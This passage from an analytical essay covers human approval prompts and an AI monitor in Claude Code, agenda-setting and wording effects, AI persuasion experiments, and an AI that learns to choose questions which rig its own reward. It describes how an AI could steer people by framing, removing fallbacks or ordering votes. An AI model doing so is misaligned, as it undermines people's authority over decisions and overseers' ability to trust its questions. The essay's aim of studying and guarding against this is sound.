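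Glöckner also doubts that depletion could have such a large effect. He puts the drop within a session at 1.96 standard deviations, whereas laboratory experiments on depletion have found effects close to zero.

### Laboratory tests of depletion

Those experiments test ego depletion, a 1998 theory that self-control is a limited supply. If it is right, people who have just used self-control on one task should do worse on the next.

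Hundreds of early experiments seemed to support the theory of ego depletion. Then 23 laboratories jointly tested it on 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the first task was too weak. In the original version, people formed a habit of crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to resist it when the rules became more complicated. The 23 laboratories gave people the complicated rules without building up the habit first.

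Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by having specialists in depletion propose the tasks. They ran the study in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Some laboratories used a version of the letter task that first built the habit, then measured how long people persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In others, people wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimation.

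The effect was 0.06 standard deviations and not statistically significant. If an effect of that size were real, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The main analysis left out 30 per cent of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. When the researchers included everyone, the effect was significant but still only 0.08. It also appeared larger among people who reported more fatigue, so some people may experience a small effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also did not find depletion in data from a separate project involving many laboratories.

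These experiments involve short tasks, usually done by students, so a whole day of difficult decisions could still have a larger effect.

### Long days in medicine

Nurses on Sweden's 1177 telephone advice line make difficult decisions all day, rating how urgently each caller needs medical attention. In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and calls reach them in more or less random order. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, used this overlap to compare tired nurses with fresh ones. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, and the afternoon nurses for little more than half an hour and taken about four.

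Before they had access to the data, the researchers registered two predictions: tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually gave for that type of problem, and they would give more urgent ratings to be safe. In about 9,600 calls from the overlap, the two groups hardly differed. A comparison of calls before and after breaks did not support the predictions either. In each of the four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect of fatigue as under the predicted effect.

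In the full set of 231,076 calls, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening. This is probably because people ring about different problems in the evening, when their local clinic is closed, but it could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

The study did not measure how tired the nurses felt, and the software that guided their assessments may have kept their ratings steady.

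Other large studies do find changes over the day, but they rely on the time or order of appointments. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) examined 262,456 consultations in Australia. For every 15 patients a doctor had already seen, the odds of prescribing antibiotics were about 9 per cent higher. The odds of prescribing statins, which reduce cholesterol, were about a fifth lower, and the odds for osteoporosis drugs were about a quarter lower.

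This fits the idea that a tired doctor finds it easier to give antibiotics to a patient who wants them than to persuade someone to start a preventive drug. But the researchers also predicted that doctors would prescribe more opioids and sedatives as the day went on, and the data did not show this. The analysis adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. People with infections may get later appointments than people booked for a check-up.

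In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in about 2 million consultations at Israeli military clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of consultations at 8 a.m. and 8.0 per cent at 4 p.m., while referrals to emergency departments rose from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend, whereas antibiotic prescriptions had risen in Australia. The researchers interpret the changes in sick leave and referrals as signs of fatigue, but another possible explanation is that soldiers who wake up ill go to the clinic first thing.

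Fatigue can seem to explain almost any change in people's choices, because whatever they switch to can be called the easier option afterwards. Andersson and colleagues had to state in advance what fatigue would do, and they compared people who were answering similar calls at the same time, so their finding of no effect is better evidence than a trend over the day. It suggests that fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason people answer an AI's questions carelessly, at least within an ordinary working day.

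### The vaccination prompt

A repeated question can keep working even when performance declines over the day. In primary care practices at the University of Pennsylvania, doctors previously had to remember to check whether a patient was due for a flu vaccine. In the 2016–17 flu season, three practices introduced an active choice. The electronic record prompted medical assistants to accept or cancel a vaccine order while they were checking a patient's vital signs. Accepted orders went to the doctor to review and sign.

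*Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) compared the practices that used the prompt with eight others over three seasons, using records for 96,291 patients. The share of eligible patients with a vaccine order rose from about 51 per cent to 59 per cent in the practices with the prompt and fell slightly in the others. After adjustment, the prompt was associated with a rise of 9.5 percentage points.

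But the prompt did not stop the ordering rate from falling during the day. Across all the practices and seasons, doctors ordered the vaccine for about 44 per cent of patients with early morning appointments and 32 per cent of those at 4 p.m. In the practices with the prompt, rates were 8 to 14 percentage points higher than before throughout the day, but the decline was about the same. By 4 p.m. the rate was 40 per cent, about what it had been at 8 a.m. before the prompt was introduced.

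The decline could come from tired staff, clinics running late, or differences between patients. The prompt helped about as much in the afternoon as in the morning. The practices chose whether to adopt it, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gain. The study covered only the first season, which is too short to show whether staff would ignore the prompt after several years.

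An earlier version, tested at one practice, sent the prompt to both doctors and assistants. Vaccine orders rose by 6.6 percentage points, but doctors complained of alert fatigue and it was unclear who should respond. Kim and colleagues report that the health system then sent the prompt only to assistants. Sending the same question to everyone can therefore interrupt more people without leading to more decisions.

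The prompt also had an advantage over many repeated questions. Doctors ordered the vaccine for a little over half of the eligible patients, so the assistants couldn't predict the answer from the previous case and had to ask the patient.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Users can predict their answers to many of an AI agent's prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented. The prompts were also often avoided, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

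Unlike an open question, a request to approve a dangerous command usually has a right answer, which is to reject it, so researchers can measure how well people are paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, in which a separate AI model judges each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

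The testers would not have been much use as a backup. Of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, they caught six.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Depletion, habituation and a reasonable belief that the prompts were harmless could all cause this decline. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

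Repetition during the session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers missed about five commands in six even near the start. Perhaps they had formed the habit of approving such prompts in earlier work, or didn't think it mattered.

The testers in this test were working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. The dangerous command never ran, even when they approved it. Developers with their own files at risk might read more carefully, so the 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of what they would catch.

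Anthropic also has an interest in reducing prompts. It published the results when it announced that the automated check would replace prompts by default for most individual and team subscribers. Fewer prompts let Claude work longer without a person, and Anthropic reports that business users of the new mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But these data have problems too, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

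An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. The check missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. According to the post, the check may be a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up" as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. So a second AI can take over much of the work of spotting dangerous commands, but it is less reliable at working out what the user has authorised, and it can't determine what the user wants if the user has never said.

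### Why a high approval rate proves little

A 97 per cent approval rate provides almost no evidence of how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic treats it as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that nobody ever rejects a harmless one:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Prompts approved |
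|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 99.900% |
| As good as the automated check | 89% | 99.911% |
| As good as the paid testers | 13.6% | 99.986% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% |

The approval rates of the best and worst reviewers differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a company that looked only at those rates could easily mistake one for the other.

Real users also reject harmless commands, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way. At an approval rate of 97 per cent, they reject 30 of every 1,000 commands. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of the rejected commands are harmless. The other could be the dangerous command or another harmless one, so the approval rate doesn't show whether users caught the dangerous command.

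Users reject 39 per cent of plans, which shows that they don't approve everything Claude puts in front of them. But this doesn't prove that they read plans carefully. They may find more to dislike in a plan because it involves choices about how to do the job.

To know whether a prompt protects anyone, a company has to measure the catch rate, the share of dangerous commands that people stop. Since such commands are rare, it will usually have to plant some, as Anthropic did, or estimate the rate from past incidents. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, so the company should also count how many harmless commands people reject.

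### When it is reasonable not to read

It can also be sensible to approve commands carelessly when few of them are dangerous. Suppose a developer needs 20 seconds to read a command properly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, she will spend about five and a half hours reading for every dangerous one she finds. That is worth it only if she would otherwise lose more than that much work to the damage. If one command in 20 were dangerous, she would find one in less than seven minutes.

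Andersson and colleagues based their predictions about nurses on a similar theory, rational inattention. It holds that people weigh the effort of taking in information against how much the information would improve their decision. When it isn't worth the effort, they rely more on what they already believe. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands already believes that the next one is probably harmless too.

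A choice that is reasonable for one person may still be bad for others. If a command deletes a database that a whole team uses, the developer who approved it bears only part of the loss, so she has too little reason to read the prompt. Her estimate of the danger may also be out of date. An agent that has run harmless tests all morning may start changing live systems in the afternoon, while its approval prompts look exactly the same.

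Websites, for example, constantly use cookie notices to ask visitors for permission to track them, and each request matters little. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, found in an experiment with 40 people that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later screen, so the extra click should not have made so much difference if they had firm views about tracking.

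Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran larger experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Even the position of the notice on the screen affected whether people responded to it. Both studies show that a website can collect many answers without learning much about what its visitors want. However, they varied the design of the notices, not how many each person had already seen, so they don't establish that repetition caused the careless answers.

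### Questions that survive repetition

People are most likely to think about their answer to a repeated question if they are asked only a few, if a wrong answer would matter, and if the answer can't be predicted from their earlier ones. The evidence is indirect, because vaccination prompts and plans differ from command prompts in many ways and none of these studies varied the three conditions separately. But the conditions make sense under all three explanations. Asking fewer questions leaves people less tired and gives them less chance to get used to the prompts, and if the AI drops the harmless questions first, each remaining one is more worth reading.

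Repetition also affects whether a question is worth asking. In the earlier example, the AI's guess had a 70 per cent chance of being right and one answer in ten was wrong, so asking was worthwhile only if the harm from a mistake exceeded 5. If a long series of questions raises the share of wrong answers to one in four, that threshold rises to 20. A question worth asking at the start of the series may therefore not be worth asking after dozens of others. The AI should ask its most important questions early and decide most of the minor ones itself, stating its assumptions. It could also cover many small decisions at once by asking for approval of a whole plan or for standing instructions.

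For the riverside, the share of housing is clearly a question for the council. The route of the path may be one too, if it determines who can reach the water. The AI can choose the benches and list them in the plan.

Important questions should also look different from routine ones. If the AI asks "Approve?" about eleven kinds of paving and then "Approve?" about building on the flood meadow, the council may not notice the change. The question "Which part of the meadow, if any, should have houses on it?" is harder to answer by reflex.

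The AI can't test whether the council is paying attention by planting a wrong answer, as a company can with dangerous commands, because every share of housing is lawful. But it could ask an important question again at a later meeting, in different words. If the council chose 60 per cent the first time and now wants 30, the AI should find out why before anyone starts building.

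## How the framing of a question steers the answer

If the council chooses 60 per cent housing at one meeting and 30 per cent at the next, it may have changed its mind, or the AI may have asked the question differently. An AI that asks people to choose still writes the question. It picks which questions to ask, which options to offer and in what order, what wording and background information to use, and what happens if people refuse every option. Any of these choices can change the answer, even when everything the AI writes is true.

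### Which questions people get

The riverside AI might ask what kind of homes to build, how tall they should be and where the road should go, but never whether to build homes at all. Every possible answer would then lead to housing. Asking which part of the flood meadow, "if any", should have houses on it would allow the answer "none".

Media researchers use the term agenda-setting for a similar effect, in which the public comes to see the issues that news organisations cover most as the important ones. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that AI writing assistants can do the same. The assistants' suggestions anchored people's thoughts around particular angles while they were still working out what to say, and affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next, although the study could not strictly establish cause and effect. If the AI asks the council three questions about rents and none about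 flooding, the council may well come to see the site mainly as a housing matter.

An AI can't ask about every decision, because people would soon stop reading the questions. It can at least list the decisions it has made, so that the council can reclaim any of them.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account of how options steer a vote. In its model, an official or committee (the agenda-setter) proposes a public budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. The agenda-setter knows what the voters want and proposes the largest budget that will pass.

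Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has an ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that ideal. If rivals could freely propose alternatives, majority voting would lead to the median voter's ideal budget, with as many voters wanting more as wanting less. The agenda-setter prevents this by offering only one alternative to the fallback. Voters can't hold out for a better offer, so they accept anything at least as good as the fallback.

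Suppose the AI puts its riverside plan to a vote of all residents. The median resident wants 40 per cent housing, and if the town rejects the AI's plan, an older one with 30 per cent takes effect. The AI leans towards 90 per cent. Suppose also that residents mind 10 points too much housing exactly as much as 10 points too little, which is stricter than the model requires. If m is the median resident's ideal and q is a fallback below it, the largest share that can pass is

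2m − q = 2 × 40 − 30 = 50

The 50 per cent plan and the older 30 per cent plan are both 10 points from the median resident's ideal. In the model, indifferent people vote yes, so she votes for the new plan. Everyone who wants more than 40 per cent prefers 50 to 30, so the plan passes. The AI doesn't get 90 per cent, but without lying it can get a quarter more housing than the median resident wants.

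The agenda-setter gains more when the fallback is worse. The AI could get 60 per cent when the fallback is 20 per cent, and 80 when it is zero. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will accept a more expensive new bridge when the old one is in worse condition, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the old one's condition.

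They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from nothing, could increase spending. An agency has more bargaining power when the alternative to its proposal is no service at all.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of the model in the 1978 paper but had not yet carried it out. In Oregon, school districts needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit based on their finances in 1916. If agenda-setters have the power described in the model, districts with a low limit should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high one. If rivals compete to make proposals, the limit should make no difference.

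The model covers a single vote in which everyone takes part and the agenda-setter knows every voter's preferences. An AI that was unsure what residents wanted would have to offer less than 50 to be safe. But if it had already asked them for their ideal shares, it would know the largest share they would accept.

### When the AI removes the fallback

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law usually fixes the fallback. An AI that writes its own question may be able to choose the fallback too, or leave it out. For example, it could ask residents to choose between 79 per cent housing and none, with no way to answer "neither". This extends the model, in which voters can always reject the proposal and keep the fallback.

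The median resident is 39 points from her ideal with 79 per cent and 40 points from it with none, so she chooses 79. So does everyone else whose ideal is above 39.5 per cent. The same residents can therefore end up with very different plans:

| What the AI asks | Result |
|---|---|
| "What share of housing do you want?", with the town adopting the median answer | 40% |
| "Do you accept 50 per cent, or shall we keep the plan for 30?" | 50% |
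| "Do you want 79 per cent or none?" | 79% |

Most residents would have rejected both 79 per cent and none if they could have kept the plan for 30. The last question removes that option, yet it may look fairer than the second because it offers two new plans that are far apart. The AI could even get 90 per cent by offering a choice between 90 and 100, but people would easily see that this question was loaded.

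Mandated choice can give more power to whoever writes the options. People's ability to refuse limits that power, and they lose that ability when they have to answer from a fixed list.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

For the share of housing, the order of votes matters little as long as 40 per cent is one of the options. With single-peaked preferences, the median resident's ideal wins a majority against any other share, whenever it comes up. But many questions have no such scale. Suppose that three councillors have to decide what to put on a strip of land by the water:

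| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Playground | Café | Allotments |
| B | Café | Allotments | Playground |
| C | Allotments | Playground | Café |

The playground beats the café by two votes to one, the café beats the allotments, and the allotments beat the playground, so no option beats both of the others. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. The AI can therefore produce any of the three results by changing the order.

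Councillors who know the order can partly defend themselves by voting tactically. Suppose the AI saves the allotments until last. Councillor A, who likes them least, can vote for the café instead of the playground in the first round. The café then beats the allotments, and A gets their second choice instead of their third. But an AI that expected tactical voting could still get the allotments by saving the playground until last. Councillor B, who likes the playground least, would then do best to vote for the allotments over the café in the first round. The allotments would then beat the playground.

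*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a theory in which an agenda-setter has almost dictatorial power over people who vote for what they like best, and much less over people who vote tactically. It argues that the theory covers too few kinds of agenda. Agendas have more influence, even over tactical voters, when they can take any form that parliamentary practice allows.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes an attempt to influence a real group's decision through its agenda. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote in one evening. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine arranged the decision as a series of votes, and the club chose the kind of fleet they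 had wanted.

One meeting doesn't prove much, since the club might have chosen that fleet anyway. Plott and Levine also ran laboratory committees, where they set members' preferences through payments and varied the agenda. These gave further evidence that the agenda could control the result. They concluded only that this works "within a range of circumstances" whose limits they did not yet know.

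People who control an agenda seem to use it to their own advantage. In the laboratory experiment in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committee chairs did this by arranging the order of proposals. The other members did little to punish them, apparently because chairs were more likely than ordinary members to return a favour.

An AI that settles a plan one question at a time also sets an agenda. Councillor A could vote tactically only because A knew what was coming next. If the AI reveals each question only after the council has answered the last one, no councillor can vote tactically in this way.

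### Wording

Two questions can mean the same thing and still get different answers. In an American polling experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, about three-quarters of those with an opinion said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether to forbid such speeches, only a little over half said yes.

Britain's Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public. For the 2014 vote on Scottish independence, the Scottish Government proposed a question beginning "Do you agree that". The Commission found that these words could lead people towards "yes", and the question on the ballot paper was "Should Scotland be an independent country?"

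Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the UK government proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should remain a member, with the answers "yes" and "no". The Electoral Commission objected that the question mentioned only one side. The final version mentioned both remaining and leaving, and voters chose between two full statements instead of "yes" and "no".

The Commission relied largely on interviews and group discussions. These can show that people find a question confusing or slanted, but not how many votes the wording would change. An AI could easily make the mistakes the Commission found. For example, "Do you agree that 60 per cent housing would suit the site?" encourages people to say yes and mentions only one share.

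A slanted frame does not always work as intended. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had chatbots present the same facts about government spending with either a pacifist or a fiscally conservative emphasis. It reports a backfire effect, though the experiment was small and exploratory. An AI can therefore distort an answer in a direction nobody intended.

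### When an AI supplies the words

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Whether the assistant favoured social media or criticised it, people who had one were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone.

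In a later survey, participants' opinions had also shifted, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Only 10 per cent of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

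In two further experiments with 2,582 people in all, some of the same researchers again found that people's views moved towards the AI's (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). The AI's suggestions had more influence when they appeared during writing than when people read them as a fixed text. Part of the influence therefore seems to come from working the AI's ideas into one's own argument, not just from learning something new.

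According to Dolan's report for PsyPost, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment, which was on standardised testing in schools. They moved even among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words. So an AI that drafts the council's reasons for a decision may affect the decision itself, even if the council rewrites the draft. The study measured only short-term effects, so it's unclear how long the change lasts.

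Summaries have a similar effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health issues. An AI summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes toward its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If this effect is real, a randomly chosen person who saw a summary would be closer to its position than one who saw none about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if summaries had no effect. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a smaller extra effect on attitudes, and no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

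*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI summary had more influence on people's judgements of products when they saw it before customers' reviews than when they saw it after. The reviews had about as much influence in either position. The 278 participants, who judged four products from Amazon, consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced their judgements more.

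The largest effects come from an AI that chooses and describes the options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to pick an e-book they could keep. They marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored at random, so a random pick would be a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models:

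| How people received the options | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

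The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and this included most people in the persuasion groups.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. Perhaps the chatbot had made them like the book, or perhaps many books would have suited them equally well. Choosing an e-book also matters much less than choosing what to build on a riverside.

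None of these experiments tested an agent's clarifying questions. These are usually shorter than an essay or a sales conversation, so they may have less influence. But they often include a summary of the situation, a few options and a recommendation, and the experiments tested very similar elements.

### Whether warnings help

Studies differ on whether it helps to warn people that an AI may be slanted. In the second of the experiments on writing assistants, some of the 1,097 participants learned about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right afterwards. Neither warning reduced the change in their opinions.

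Orchinik and Rand (2026) had more success in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's minds about a political subject, usually housing policy. Some first read a short notice that developers and others can instruct AI models to persuade, and that these models may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in opinions by 48 per cent (margin of error 37 to 60 per cent). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference beyond the general notice.

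Without the notice, people's answers moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who start with an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them. If so, the notice blocked more than half of the real persuasion.

In the book experiment, the label and warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error, calculated roughly from the published standard errors, allows for a reduction of up to about 12 points. Even a reduction that large would remove less than a third of the chatbot's effect, measured against a random pick.

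These experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one warning clearly worked. Perhaps people can recognise and resist an argument in a conversation, but find it harder to resist a suggestion that has become part of their own writing. With the books, people may have believed the warning and still thought the recommended book sounded good. They could not easily find out what the chatbot would have recommended without a sponsor.

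A note that the AI may lean towards housing could likewise make the riverside councillors more careful, but it wouldn't give them the park plan that the AI left out.

### The reply that every question has a frame

A defender of the AI could reply that every question has some frame, because one option has to come first and any wording will suit somebody. They could then argue that if influence is unavoidable, it can't be an objection to how the AI asks.

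In the book experiment, the chatbot had to put some book first, but it did not have to argue for the sponsored ones, so most of its influence was avoidable. Sponsored books made up 26.8 per cent of choices when the chatbot listed them first with neutral descriptions, and 61.2 per cent when it argued for them.

The reply is stronger when people have no settled view. If the council forms its preference while reading the question, there may be no "true" answer for the AI to distort. But then the wording influences the decision even more, and whoever writes the question is partly making a decision that was meant to be left to the council.

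Not all influence is harmful. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews research on the Habermas Machine, an AI from Google DeepMind that reads a group's opinions and writes statements the group might agree on. It did better than human mediators at finding common ground, and groups ended up less divided. But after people criticised its first drafts, it tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Some towns might welcome that and others might not, so it is better for people to know about it.

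Influence is more objectionable when it is one-sided. One way to check for this is to ask whether the AI would have written the same question if it leaned the other way. An AI that wanted as little housing as possible could offer the town 1 per cent or 80. The median resident would choose 1 per cent, because it is one point closer to her ideal. The same town can therefore end up with 79 per cent or 1 per cent, depending on which way the AI leans. If the AI instead asks residents to name any share from 0 to 100 per cent, its lean can affect the result much less.

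Hidden influence is worse than open influence because people can't try to correct for it. The writers who thought a slanted assistant was balanced had no reason to look for the other side. But openness isn't enough, since more than half the participants chose a sponsored book even though it was labeled "Sponsored".

Slanted framing is also more serious when the same slant reaches many people. A slanted question from one council's clerk affects one town, but a single AI model may write questions for thousands of towns and millions of users. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that a biased model used in writing assistants could shift the views of a whole population if many people use it.

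Suppose an assistant's wording moves 3 per cent of its users from "no" to "yes". If everyone uses that assistant, a national vote moves by 3 points, enough to turn 48.5 per cent support into 51.5. If people are instead spread evenly over 100 assistants, each equally likely to move 3 per cent of its users in either direction, most of the shifts cancel out, leaving a typical overall shift of 3/√100, or 0.3 points. Each user is steered just as much in both cases, but only the single assistant is likely to change the result.

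### "Neither", random order and rival framers

A "neither" option lets people refuse again. If rejecting both 79 per cent and none means keeping the plan for 30, most residents will reject both. But the option doesn't get the town to 40, because the AI can still offer 50. How well it protects people also depends on what happens if they choose it. If "neither" leaves the site vacant, the AI can get 80 per cent. The question should therefore include the outcome of "neither", and somebody other than the AI should decide that outcome.

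Letting people name their own option helps more. This is easy when the choice is a share of housing but harder when it is a building layout.

Random order works well when many people answer. If half the residents see the café first and half see the playground first, any advantage from coming first roughly cancels out in the total. The town can also compare the two halves to see how large the advantage was. The AI can test wording by giving different versions to different residents. If the versions produce different results, the town should be wary of relying on any one of them.

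When one council answers one question, random order makes the bias unpredictable but doesn't remove it. If majority preferences form a cycle, a random order of votes makes the winner depend on chance rather than on the AI, but the result is still arbitrary. Random order also doesn't correct one-sided descriptions, which had far more effect than position in the book experiment.

Sometimes a fixed order is better. Customers' reviews had about as much influence in either position, while the AI summary had more when it came first. The AI could therefore show the council some residents' own comments before its summary of them. That wouldn't help if the AI picked only the comments that favoured housing.

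One direct way to weaken an agenda-setter's monopoly is to let others make proposals too. Suppose the AI proposes 50 per cent housing, and a parks group that wants as little housing as possible may then propose an alternative. The median resident's ideal is 40 per cent, so the group can win by offering 31, which is 9 points away instead of 10. If the AI expects this, it does best to propose 40 at the start, because the group can then offer nothing that the median resident likes better. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between agenda-setters would lead to the median or leave them with some of their power.

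In this example, competition works because the parks group leans the other way and knows what residents want. A second copy of the same AI would probably share the first one's lean, and so might a different model trained on similar data. Competition also gives people more options and arguments to read, which can overload them. In a simpler version, a parks group and a housing group could check the AI's draft before the vote. Each is likely to notice words or omissions that favour the other side, as the Electoral Commission did when it noticed that a question about remaining in the European Union hadn't mentioned leaving.

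## Why an AI that learns from answers may pick its questions to suit itself

An AI can come to favour housing even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a developer scores the riverside AI on how well its finished plan achieves whatever the town says it wants. Rows of standard houses are much easier to plan well than a wetland park that has to hold back floods, so the AI can expect a higher score if the town asks for houses. This gives it a reason to ask the people most likely to want houses, or to word the question so that more people ask for them.

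A person's answer tells the AI what to do and also sets the standard for scoring its work, so the AI can get an easier standard by choosing which question to ask. The wording of a question can steer people even when nobody gains from it, and here the AI has an incentive to look for wording that steers them toward the easier standard.

### A child who asks one parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer permanently becomes the child's goal. Banking is the easier career, so the banking goal brings a reward of 10 and the medical goal a reward of 1. The child knows how likely each parent is to give each answer, and wants as much reward as possible from whichever goal the answer sets.

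What the child can do depends on the parents:

| What the parents will say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Either thing with equal chance, independently of each other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

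If the parents agree on a career, there is a right answer before the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that in the second case the child is not really learning at all.

In the middle case, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask, because both are equally likely to recommend it. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's career depends on which one it asks.

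Equal rewards for the two careers would remove the child's temptation in the last case but leave the process riggable. Any small difference, such as one parent living closer, would then determine the career.

### The two properties in symbols

A complete history, h, is everything the learner has done and observed. The environment, μ (mu), is in this example the pair of answers the parents would give, and ξ (xi) is the learner's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function, R, scores every history. The learning process, ρ (rho), gives the probability of each reward function given a complete history, written P(R | h, ρ).

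The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η (eta) assigns probabilities to the reward functions from the environment alone, and for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The environment determines how likely each goal is to be the right one, and the learner's observations only provide information about which environment it is in.

The middle case fails this test. Hearing "banker" from the mother makes it certain that banking is the right goal, so it must be right in every environment where she says "banker", including the one where the father says "doctor". But hearing "doctor" from the father makes it equally certain that medicine is the right goal in that same environment. They can't both be certain, so no such rule exists.

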